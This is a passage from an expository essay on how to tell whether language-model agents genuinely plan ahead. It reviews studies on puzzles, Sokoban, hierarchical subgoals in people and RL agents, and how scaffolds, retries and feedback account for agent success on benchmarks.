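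Questions about single steps depended mainly on the first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning. Questions about reachability and landmarks depended more on the second, which they call structural enumeration. Larger models and written reasoning improved operational reasoning but had almost no effect on structural enumeration, and the scratch files did not help with it either.

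To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on whether a goal was reachable rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem. But the correct list barely changed its accuracy on landmarks, and raised its accuracy on action reachability only from 7% to 10%. The evidence that the model is limited by a failure to enumerate states therefore comes mainly from one of the three tasks.

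Operational reasoning is close to having a transition model, but an agent that compares possible futures needs something closer to structural enumeration. Models could produce more valid plans entirely because their operational reasoning improved. But the study included no frontier models, and the models that beat classical planners may have improved at both.

### Sliding puzzles

Sliding puzzles are useful because a program can generate new boards and compute the length of the shortest solution. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. They tested four models on 50 boards without letting them run code. The best, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 30%. It solved 68% when allowed up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid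 board, with a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution. In these runs, its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21.

In another condition, the models chose one move at a time from a list of valid moves, and none solved a single board. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board every time. The researchers see this as a failure to plan even when the models didn't have to track the board. But each call gave the model only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, so it could not carry a plan from one call to the next. A good planner could still have worked out a new solution on each call and played the first move of that solution, so the result counts against these models. It is weaker evidence about a model that is allowed to write out a whole solution.

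These results are from 2025 models, and newer models do better. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, collected 8,400 complete plans for the larger four-by-four puzzle, again without tools or feedback. Some models solved every board. Cheng and Ling split each model's score into three factors: whether its moves were legal, whether its legal plans reached the goal, and how close its successful plans came to the shortest length. Even for the models that never failed, plans were further from the shortest length when the shortest solution was longer. A search that runs out of computation would produce this pattern, but so would placing the tiles one row at a time, as many people do. An evaluator could distinguish the two by checking whether the extra moves come from finishing rows in a fixed order.

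### New domains and dead ends

To test whether a model relies on rules learned in training, an evaluator can invent a domain, or at least choose one that the model was not trained on. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) tested a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that had been trained on planning problems. The model did well on new problems from its training domains but solved none of 500 problems from two other domains. In those two domains it rarely attempted an impossible action, but it wandered or went in loops, as one would expect of an agent that had learned which actions were allowed but relied on rules specific to its training domains to choose between them.

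Larger models can now do very well in unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals an agent must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. According to R&D World, every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark was released, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% using OpenAI software that preserves its reasoning between calls. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed. These results are strong evidence against remembered solutions and blind trial and error. But the agent sees the result of every action, so it could learn a rule in a game's early levels and follow it in the later ones.

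A model that scores high in one new setting can score low in another. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about knots, enclosures and other spatial relations, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level it scored 82%, while people scored almost 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outscored the classical planners, averaged 4.2%. It also did badly on the questions that required no planning, so it may not have understood the puzzles well enough to plan.

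Evaluators can also build problems around dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tested models on Sokoban boards chosen for such delayed consequences, showing them the board only at the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% of the boards with two boxes, 42% with three and 19% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 44% to 17%. Avoiding corners is an easy rule to learn, so success with two boxes is weak evidence of lookahead. With more boxes, a push can make the board unsolvable just because of where the other boxes are, so simple rules cover fewer cases.

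Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable problems among their 50 tasks, and the models recognised them as unsolvable in fewer than 10% of attempts. An agent that follows a rule such as "clear the block, then move it" will write out a plan even when no valid plan exists. The models tested were older and smaller, so the figure probably doesn't hold for current frontier models.

### Choosing between the tests

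Each of these choices removes a different rival to the lookahead claim.

| Choice | Rival it removes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Solutions recalled from their wording | Recognising the puzzle by its structure; any domain rule |
| Larger problems | A stored solution for each problem; luck | A domain rule carried out without slips |
| An invented domain | Rules learned for that domain in training | A rule worked out from the description, or from feedback |
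| Scoring by shortest plan | Wasteful rules, such as clearing everything to the table | A rule that gives shortest plans on the problems used |
| Dead ends, without feedback | Acting first and correcting later | Learned warning signs for the common dead ends |

Renaming and enlarging are easy, but they hardly affect domain rules, so an evaluator who wants to test for lookahead should put more effort into the last three. A good test would combine an invented domain, in which an attractive first move sometimes leads to a dead end, with a requirement that the model write its whole plan before seeing any result. The evaluator should make pairs of problems that look alike but need different first moves, and check that no short program can solve both without search.

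The number of objects is a poor guide to how hard such problems are. Across three of the domains that Debnath and colleagues studied, it had an average correlation of 0.66 with the length of the shortest plan. A standard estimate from classical planning, calculated as if actions never undid anything, had a correlation of 0.93. Evaluators can use this estimate to match the difficulty of their problems before they change the names or add dead ends.

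Even in an invented domain, a model might consider several approaches in its reasoning, discover a rule that always works, and then apply it for the next thousand steps. It would have looked ahead when choosing the rule but not when choosing each step, so the evaluator would have to specify which choice the lookahead claim is about.

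## Checking whether hierarchical success comes from hierarchical planning

An agent that plans hierarchically plans first over subgoals and then over actions. Finishing a task with several stages doesn't show that an agent planned this way, because a task can have nested parts, and the agent's behaviour can follow those parts, without any planning over subgoals.

A task can force an agent's behaviour into stages even if the agent doesn't plan in stages. For example, a robot in a hall may have to fetch a key, unlock a door and switch on a lamp in the room beyond. No robot can reach the lamp without opening the door, or open the door without the key, so every successful robot goes through the same three stages. A robot could do this using a stored table that gives the next move for each position, with and without the key. Such a table is a flat policy, which chooses each action from the current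 situation and the final goal without first choosing a subgoal. A language-model agent might also list the three stages before it starts, but it could write that list from general knowledge and never use it to choose its actions.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that a flat policy, which makes a new decision at every step, can be optimal when the agent sees the full state and the future depends only on that state and the agent's actions. So on such tasks, some flat policy could do at least as well as any hierarchical agent. Flat and hierarchical agents differ in how much work it takes to find good actions.

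### How much each procedure has to search

Suppose the robot's trip has three legs of four steps each, with three options at every step. A flat planner that considers every sequence for the whole trip compares 3¹² = 531,441 sequences. A planner that knows the three subgoals can search each leg separately and compare only 3 × 3⁴ = 243 sequences, while a cached policy doesn't search any.

| Legs of four steps | Flat search | Subgoal search | Cached policy |
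|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 162 | 0 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 243 | 0 |
| 4 | 43,046,721 | 324 | 0 |

Adding legs should therefore reveal a flat planner, because each new leg multiplies its thinking time by 81, while the subgoal planner's grows only in proportion to the number of legs. To tell the subgoal planner from the cached policy, an evaluator should lengthen the legs instead. With three legs of six steps, the subgoal planner must compare 2,187 sequences, nine times as many as before, while the cached policy still looks up one action per step.

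For a language model, the evaluator could count reasoning tokens instead of seconds. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's steady token use per step in Blocksworld is equally consistent with a stored rule and with a planner whose subgoals stay the same number of steps apart.

These predictions assume exhaustive search and known subgoals. A robot that knew the three subgoals but not their order would have to consider six orders and up to 1,458 sequences. A flat planner can also save work by noticing when different sequences lead to the same place. Breadth-first search explores everything one step away, then two steps away, and so on. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, explain that it takes time in proportion to the number of states. In a small hall, a flat planner might finish too quickly for its thinking time to reveal anything.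 They calculate that in an environment with a billion states, flat search needs about a billion units of time and memory, while a planner with an efficient nine-level hierarchy needs about 19, because it works out only the part of the route just ahead.

An agent can also plan at one level and use stored responses at the other. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) describes an agent that groups the cells of a grid into rooms, plans a route from room to room, and uses learned routines to get from one room to the next. Increasing the distance between rooms would add little to this agent's thinking time, even though it does plan over subgoals.

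### Goals that interfere with each other

Subgoal search saves time by ignoring some possibilities, so it can make mistakes that a thorough flat search would avoid. The Sussman anomaly, a Blocksworld problem that Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s, causes one such mistake. C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to get A on B and B on C.

```
start          goal

                A
C               B
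A   B           C
```

The shortest plan has three moves, if a lift and the placement that follows it count as one move. An agent that completes one subgoal before it considers the other needs five or seven, depending on which it pursues first.

```
shortest plan (3):    C to table, B onto C, A onto B

"A on B" first (5):   C to table, A onto B,
                      A to table, B onto C, A onto B

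"B on C" first (7):   B onto C,
                      B to table, C to table, A onto B,
                      A to table, B onto C, A onto B
```

In both of the longer plans, the agent has to undo a subgoal it has already achieved, so a solution of five or seven moves would be good evidence that the agent pursues its goals separately. It would not show that the agent plans over those goals, because a simple routine could produce the same solution by taking the first unmet goal on the list, clearing whatever is in the way, and repeating.

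Reversing the order in which the problem lists the two goals would help to separate these explanations. The routine should switch between five moves and seven. An agent that compares both orders, but always finishes one subgoal before starting the next, should choose five either way. (So would an agent with a habit of starting at the top of the tower.)

A three-move plan is less informative. A flat search would find it, and so would a subgoal planner that starts with "C on the table" and builds upward. The table rule also takes only three moves, because C is the only block that has to come down. The puzzle is also a textbook example, so a language model may have memorized the answer. A better test would use new problems in which the goals interfere with each other and the table rule takes extra moves.

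Many standard problems have little interference of this kind. Lipovetzky and Geffner show in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* that many benchmark problems are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. For goals made of several facts, they use a simple search that doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, both to divide the goal into subgoals and to reach each one. A long list of goals is therefore weak evidence that a task requires sophisticated planning.

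### Recombining, interrupting and timing the parts

Three further tests follow from the same reasoning. In one, the evaluator sets a task that combines parts of familiar ones. Suppose a robot has practised fetching a key and opening a door with it, and also fetching a cup and rinsing it at the sink. The evaluator asks for a clean key. A robot with one stored sequence for each job has no next step after it picks up the key, while a subgoal planner can join the first half of one job to the second half of the other. A flat planner could also solve the problem, so success rules out stored sequences but doesn't show that the planning is hierarchical. The request should mention only the final goal, because a robot told to "fetch the key, then rinse it" could run two stored routines without planning.

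The evaluator could also make a subgoal useless partway through. While the robot is walking to the cupboard for the key, somebody unlocks the door and tells the robot. A robot replaying a stored sequence will fetch the key anyway. A flat planner that replans at every step will turn around immediately, as will a subgoal planner that keeps reconsidering its subgoals. But some hierarchical agents reconsider only after reaching a subgoal or after a fixed number of steps. Such a robot would keep walking to the cupboard until then, so the evaluator should record when the robot changes course as well as whether it does. A cached policy could also turn around immediately if its training included doors that opened unexpectedly.

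Pauses are another clue. A flat planner that works out the whole route in advance should do most of its thinking before the first step. A subgoal planner that works out each leg when it gets there should pause at the start of each one, and a cached policy should hardly pause. But pauses at boundaries can have other causes. Tomov and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lynn and colleagues in which 78 people pressed a different key combination for each item in a sequence. They slowed down more when the sequence jumped to a distant part of its underlying network than when it jumped to a nearby one. Nobody had to plan a route, so the extra delay may have been surprise. A language model might also write more at the start of a stage because people do so in the texts it learned from.

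### Subgoals in human planning

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people discover useful subgoals for themselves. In the first experiment, 40 people learned which of a virtual town's ten locations were next to each other, without seeing a map. The town had two halves joined by a single link. When asked for the best site for a bus stop, people chose the two locations at that link 4.4 times as often as the others, after an adjustment for chance. In a second experiment, ten people named locations on the shortest route between two places in a different town, and they tended to name the bottleneck first.

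The bus-stop result shows that people knew where the bottleneck was, but they could have known this and still planned their routes one step at a time. Naming the bottleneck first is closer to evidence about planning. The third experiment is also closer. In it, 21 people judged whether a location lay on the shortest route, and they answered faster when the location was at the boundary between two regions, as expected if they plan from region to region before filling in the steps.

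The fourth experiment examined the moves people made in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some problems have two shortest solutions, one of which crosses a single boundary between regions of the puzzle while the other crosses two. Flat planning gives no reason to prefer either. Of the 35 participants, 17 took the one-boundary route more often and seven took the two-boundary route more often.

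Tomov and colleagues went further by creating the regions through training. They taught 87 people to travel around a ring of ten subway stations. The ring itself had no divisions, but most practice trips stayed within one of three groups of stations.

```
[ 1  2  3 ]  [ 4  5  6 ]  [ 7  8  9  10 ]   (10 leads back to 1)
```

The researchers then asked for a trip from 6 to 1, which takes five steps in either direction. The route through 5 crosses one boundary between groups, while the route through 7 crosses two. Of the 87 people, 58 set off towards 5.

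In the next experiment, the researchers removed station 10, which made the route through 7 one step shorter. After training with similar groups, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route. People trained on random trips, or in a way that encouraged more suitable groups, did this significantly less often. The mistake is better evidence of a hierarchy than a correct answer would be, because a good flat planner would have taken the shorter route.

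A simpler explanation was that people just associated 5 with 6, because the practice trips from 4 to 6 passed through 5. To rule this out, Tomov and colleagues ran a third experiment with 127 people. They chose practice trips that produced groups in which the route through 7 crossed fewer boundaries, without making 7 appear with 6 more often. People came to prefer 7, and the preference reversed when the researchers changed the training again.

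These results describe groups of people, and a single choice is weak evidence of how any one person plans. If a subgoal planner chooses station 5 two-thirds of the time and a flat planner chooses it half the time, the likelihood ratio from one choice is only 1.33. An evaluator testing an AI agent can repeat the experiment with new station names until the pattern is clear.

Subgoals mostly helped people in these studies, but a hierarchy can also make planning harder. Solway and colleagues simulated agents learning to cross a building with four rooms. An agent with routines for reaching the doorways learned faster than a flat agent, while one with routines for reaching certain corners learned much more slowly. So if an agent doesn't benefit from subgoals, that is weak evidence that it has none.

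### Agents built with and without subgoals

When researchers build the agents themselves, they know which ones use subgoals and can compare the designs directly. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a flat planner with a hierarchical one, both of which search at decision time using a learned world model. The flat planner searches over sequences of ordinary actions. The hierarchical planner starts by searching over larger jumps, using a second model that predicts further ahead. The first state predicted by that search becomes the subgoal for a short-range search over ordinary actions.

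In one task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The researchers varied the distance to the goal, measured in time steps.

| Planner | Parameters | Success at distance 50 | Success at distance 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, small | 44 million | 55% | 17% |
| Flat, large | 98 million | 35% | 15% |
| Hierarchical | 94 million | 78% | 61% |

The large flat model and the hierarchical one are almost the same size, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. But the large flat model did worse than the small flat model, so the small one is the stronger baseline. In the hardest mazes, the hierarchical planner reached 83%, while the paper gives 44% for the flat planner in one comparison and 63% in another, so the size of that gain is less certain. All of these agents look ahead, so the experiments isolate the benefit of subgoals rather than of planning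 itself.

In one test, a real robot arm had to pick up a cup or a box and place it somewhere else, which required first moving away from its goal. The flat planner never succeeded, while the hierarchical one succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. When the researchers gave both planners a picture of the arm grasping the object as an intermediate goal, both succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The flat planner's world model had been good enough, but its search had failed to find the intermediate step. Someone who saw only the 80% success rate could not tell whether the planner or a person had chosen the subgoal.

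Subgoals can also help agents that do no search. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) built an agent from two policies. Every eight steps, the upper policy issued a short command, such as "Drop it", and the lower policy turned it into movements. The agent had to find the right key object, place it on a sensor to open a gate, and get the apple behind the gate. A flat agent with access to the same data learned only the easy versions of the task, while the two-policy agent also learned the hard ones. The upper policy produced commands from its training without comparing possible futures, so even proof that an agent uses subgoals would not establish that it plans over them.

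Nachum and colleagues investigated what besides planning could explain the benefit, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross mazes and push blocks. Hierarchical agents learned the four tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent, taking 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. With rewards summed over several steps, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

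"Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?" attributes most of the benefit of hierarchy in its tasks to better exploration. An agent that commits to a subgoal for several steps travels further and reaches more useful situations than one that varies each small movement at random. Two flat agents with similarly persistent exploration matched the hierarchical agents on all but one task each. The study tested only a few designs and did not examine whether hierarchy helps with transfer to new tasks, so its conclusion may not hold more widely.

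Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because hierarchical agents also do well when they learn from a fixed set of recordings. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, found other advantages in this setting. It is easier to tell a good action from a bad one when the goal is close, and recordings contain more examples of good actions for nearby goals than for distant ones.

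Zhou and Kao gave these advantages to a flat policy. They trained a helper policy on nearby goals, then trained the flat policy to copy the helper's actions toward subgoals along the recorded routes, with more weight on subgoals that brought the final goal closer. The finished policy receives only the current state and the final goal, and generates no subgoals when it acts. In a giant maze where a simulated humanoid may need up to 3,000 steps, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL, a leading hierarchical agent. With a four-legged robot in a giant maze, the success rates were 73% and 65%. The two agents were nearly equal in the smaller versions of these mazes.

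Even when hierarchy can make an agent more successful, its success may therefore not be evidence of hierarchy. The comparisons measure how often each known design succeeds, but an evaluator who starts from a success must consider which other designs could have produced it. Suppose the initial probability that an unknown agent uses subgoals is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the only alternative is the large flat planner, one success on Push-T at distance 50 multiplies the odds by 78/35 and raises the probability to 36%. If the only alternative is the small flat planner, the probability rises only to 26%. In the giant humanoid maze, if the two candidates are HIQL and Zhou and Kao's flat policy, a success lowers the probability of subgoals from 20% to 8%, because the flat policy succeeds about three times as often as HIQL.

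## Separating the model's planning from tools, feedback and retries

A subgoal, a correction or a second attempt can come from the program around a language model as easily as from the model itself. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program, or scaffold, a "harness". The scaffold writes the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the state. Each of these jobs can raise the success rate on long tasks without any lookahead.

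### How an unreliable agent finishes a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose the loop shows the agent its errors, and the agent repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, so the chance rises to

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

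The agent chooses its steps no better than before. Without feedback, it would have to choose the right step 99.9% of the time to do as well.

Retries can have a similar effect. If an agent completes a task only 20% of the time, but gets ten independent attempts and a test that recognises a success, its chance is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

So a success rate of about 90% could come from an agent that hardly ever errs, one that errs and repairs, or one that usually fails but can retry. Success on a long task measures how rarely errors go uncorrected. An agent with one uncorrected error per hundred steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and lowering the rate to one per thousand raises that length to 693 steps. A tenfold increase in the length of the tasks an agent can finish might therefore come entirely from clearer error messages.

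Looking ahead matters most when the agent can't repair its errors. In the next table, the error rate stays at 1% per step, and only the share of errors the agent can repair changes.

| Errors the agent can repair | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

In the bottom row, even a perfect planner could add only one percentage point. Much software work resembles that row, because a programmer can undo almost any edit. Tasks nearer the top are better for testing whether lookahead helps.

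Some researchers now measure execution as a separate ability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), for example, uses a synthetic task to measure how standard and "thinking" models execute over long horizons. A synthetic task suits this purpose because an evaluator can lengthen it without making any single step harder.

### Declared plans and executed plans

The arithmetic shows that a scaffold could account for success on a long task. To find out how much it does account for, researchers can keep the model the same and change the scaffold. Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues did this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three conditions:

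- In the first, the model acted one step at a time in a ReAct loop (short for "reasoning and acting"), with no declared plan.
- In "Plan+ReAct", the model chose a type of plan and wrote one. The same loop then ran with the plan in the prompt, but nothing made the model follow it.
- In "Planning-as-Routing", the model chose a type of plan, and a program built for that type controlled the run.

The model could choose from four planning modes. A predefined plan stays fixed from the start. A sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and passes them to separate calls to the model. In search mode, the model proposes up to four different plans.

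The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified.

In Plan+ReAct, agents carried out their declared steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between, in 12% (Gemma on SWE-bench) to 68% (DeepSeek on WebArena) of runs. The share generally fell as plans grew longer. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept the order in 50% of its runs with four or five declared steps, 5% with six or seven, and none with eight or more.

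One ALFWorld run shows how an agent can declare a plan and then merely react. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It declared a search between two plans, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. It then opened the fridge, took a tomato from the countertop, and spent its remaining actions opening, closing and examining the microwave and heating the tomato. An agent that compared no plans might also have checked the fridge first and then the countertop.

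Departing from the planned order doesn't show that the agent failed to plan, though. Sequential mode lets the agent revise its remaining steps, and DeepSeek chose that mode for most ALFWorld tasks, so some of its departures may have been sensible replanning. The measure is also noisy. When two people judged 100 of the runs, they agreed on 71%, which is 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The automatic check's agreement with each of them was about as weak (0.31 and 0.34).

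The differences in success were much larger on some benchmarks than on others. These are the results for DeepSeek:

| Benchmark | No declared plan | Plan in the prompt | Declared mode enforced | Best single mode enforced on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
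| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

The study raised success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92% by forcing search mode on every task, whatever mode the model had declared. Enforcing the model's own choice gave 72%. The models' choices also seem to have had little to do with the task, since shuffling them randomly among the tasks would have produced about the same success rate.

On ALFWorld and WebArena, the advantage of the special programs was greatest on longer tasks, where the ordinary loop did much worse. "Longer" is relative, since expert solutions to ALFWorld tasks average between four and nine steps, depending on the type of task. The model was the same throughout, so someone who saw only the 92% and attributed it to good planning by DeepSeek would be crediting the model with the scaffold's work.

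### What enforcing a plan means

The agents' success doesn't show that following a plan caused it, because the prompts for the predefined, hierarchical and search programs instructed the model to treat its part of the plan as a "hint" and ignore it if the task needed something else. The programs gave the model the parts in order but didn't ensure that it carried them out.

On SWE-bench, DeepSeek often didn't carry out its plans. In hierarchical mode, they averaged nearly 14 parts, of which it completed about two. It completed the whole plan on only 0.5% of the tasks in the one set of runs where the researchers measured this. Yet hierarchical was its most successful mode, fixing 44% of the bugs, so most of these successes did not depend on completing the plan. The subgoals may have helped the agent find the right file, or the extra calls may have given it more chances to notice a mistake.

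In this study, the program carried out each candidate plan in the environment, which it reset before each one. A language model then read summaries of the runs and picked the best. The agent found out the consequences of its plans by trying them, whereas the definition of Bush and colleagues requires it to predict them, so the name "search" is also misleading if it suggests lookahead. A robot that could reset its hall after every mistake would not need to predict where the key was. Most real websites and databases cannot be reset this way.

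How good a plan looked was also a poor predictor of success. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade DeepSeek's and Qwen's ALFWorld plans without seeing what happened next. The correlation between a plan's grade and success on the task was never above 0.18. DeepSeek's plans got the lowest grades in search mode, but DeepSeek succeeded most often in that mode.

### Trying every mode on every task

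The researchers also ran all four modes on every task, regardless of which mode the model chose. The results form a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each mode, containing a 1 where the mode solved the task and a 0 where it didn't. The average of a column is that mode's success rate. The share of rows with at least one 1 is the success rate an agent could achieve if it always chose a mode that worked, when there was one.

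The matrix can also show how much a success reveals about the procedure behind it. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the four modes' success rates add up to 2.95, so an average of 2.95 modes solved each task. Since 95.3% of tasks were solved by at least one mode, an average of about 3.1 of the four modes solved each of those tasks (2.95 / 0.953). The same calculation gives between 1.5 and 2.9 for the other models and benchmarks.

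Suppose an evaluator knows that DeepSeek solved one of these tasks, but not which mode it used, and considers all four equally likely beforehand.

| Mode | Success rate | Probability before the success | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 91.8% | 25% | 31% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 25% | 29% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 25% | 21% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 25% | 19% |

One success barely changes the probabilities, even though the modes have quite different success rates. A long series of successes would favour search more clearly, but only over the three other modes in the table. The evaluator would still have to consider agents that the table leaves out, such as one that makes several ordinary attempts.

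### Equalising the number of attempts

Search mode ran an average of 3.3 candidate plans per ALFWorld task with DeepSeek, while the ordinary loop ran once. To make the comparison fairer, Oota and colleagues gave the ordinary loop three attempts and used the same kind of judge to choose among them.

| ALFWorld | One ordinary attempt | Three, judge chooses | Three, any success counts | Search mode |
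|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

The extra attempts reproduce about a fifth of search mode's improvement over one ordinary attempt for DeepSeek, and about half for Qwen. On SWE-bench, three ordinary attempts beat search mode by about one percentage point for both models. How much retries explain therefore depends on the model and the task, so the result of a control run on one benchmark may not hold for another.

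The table also shows that the calculation for ten attempts was optimistic because it treated the attempts as independent. If DeepSeek's three attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded on 1 − 0.56³ = 82% of the tasks. The actual figure was 60%, because the agent tended to fail the same tasks again. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest still scores 20% after ten attempts. The judge reduced DeepSeek's 60% by seven percentage points by picking failed runs over successful ones.

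Part of search mode's remaining advantage may come from its prompt, which asked for plans that differed in a meaningful way, for example by guessing a different location for the object. Three attempts are more useful if each looks in a different place. Proposing different plans is partly the model's own ability, but it doesn't require predicting how any of them will turn out.

Extra attempts also explain most of the apparent benefit of matching the mode to the task. With DeepSeek, running each of the four modes once solved 95.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, while running search mode three times solved 97.8%. In both cases, a task counted as solved if any run succeeded.

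### What the labels "breadth-first" and "depth-first" describe

People sometimes infer an agent's algorithm from the design of its loop. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) classifies agents that choose one action at a time as breadth-first search, and agents that write a full plan in advance as depth-first search.

But breadth-first search keeps track of every option as it moves outward, while an agent that acts one step at a time takes one action and drops the others. Shahnovsky and Dror reason that the model implicitly generates and compares possible actions, but the loop provides no evidence of this, because it would look the same if the model produced one action without comparing it to any others. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another, while an agent that writes a single plan may never consider a second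 branch.

The two agents tested on WebArena were also more alike than their labels suggest. Both chose each action after seeing the current page, but the "full-plan" agent also had its plan in the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, the step-by-step agent solved 38.4% of the 812 tasks and the full-plan agent solved 36.3%. That difference of about 17 tasks could easily be due to chance.

Labels of this kind can still be accurate for a scaffold whose code runs a tree search. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls tree-search methods "planning scaffolds", which correctly attributes the search to the scaffold.

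### Committing to a plan and withholding feedback

An agent that must write out its whole plan before it acts can't use the results of early steps to choose later ones. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares full plans with step-by-step action on questions that an agent answers by calling tools. One example asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent has to look up Google and Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two companies' employee counts.

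Acting step by step had no consistent advantage over using full plans across four models and five sets of questions. On one set, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% correctly with full plans and 91.2% step by step. On another, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% with full plans and 69.1% step by step. Qwen3-235B did better step by step on questions that required searching Wikipedia, where it scored 61.5%, versus 51.7% using full plans. Acting step by step typically used two to three times as many input tokens as using full plans.

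Feedback sometimes led an agent into a loop. Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call on 36% of the questions in one set when it acted step by step, but never when it used full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan may lead the model to change its approach.

These results suggest that the agents didn't need to see every result before choosing the next step. They don't show what the agents could do without feedback, because the full-plan agent could write a new plan after a failed tool call, and both agents could retry up to eight times. The prompt also contained ten worked examples similar to the question, so the model might have adapted one of those plans without comparing alternatives. Committing to a plan rules out reacting step by step, but the plan can also come from a domain rule or a remembered solution.

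Tools can also correct the model's mistakes. In the database questions, if the model wrote "employees" but the database used "employee_counts", the tool could use another language model to find the right name. When the researchers switched this off, most scores fell by less than five percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash acting step by step lost almost 18 points on one set, so that share of its success had depended on the tool.

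Removing feedback altogether makes the task harder in more than one way. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a complete plan with no feedback in one test and predicted the next one to three actions from the record of a run so far in another. All 12 models scored lower on complete plans. GPT-4o scored 57.6% on next actions and 19.5% on complete plans, while GPT-5 dropped only slightly, from 77.4% to 74.5%. The two tests used different sets of tasks, but a gap also appeared when both used the same 300 underlying cases.

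A complete plan has more steps where the model can make a mistake, so this gap doesn't by itself show a lack of foresight. If a model gets a stretch of one to three actions right 57.6% of the time, it will get three such stretches right about 19% of the time, so GPT-4o's low score could reflect ordinary errors adding up. A fairer test would use the same number of actions in both conditions and change only whether the model sees the results in between.

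Sun and colleagues also removed a tool that the task needed. A model that works through its plan should detect the missing tool and refuse before it starts. GPT-5 refused in 75% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. A model may be able to refuse without looking ahead, just by comparing the request with the list of tools, but a model that carries on has missed a consequence it could have predicted.

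Researchers can withhold feedback in software repair simply by preventing the agent from running tests. Oota and colleagues did this in all their SWE-bench runs, and DeepSeek still fixed 38% of the bugs with no declared plan. It can't have fixed those by editing until the tests passed, but it could have remembered some of the published fixes.

### Replacing the plan with a wrong one

An evaluator can test whether an agent's written plan guides its actions by changing the plan and seeing whether the actions change too. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, came close to this test with 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. SWE-agent gives the model a standard plan, which is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed the whole plan in some runs and removed, added or reordered steps in others.

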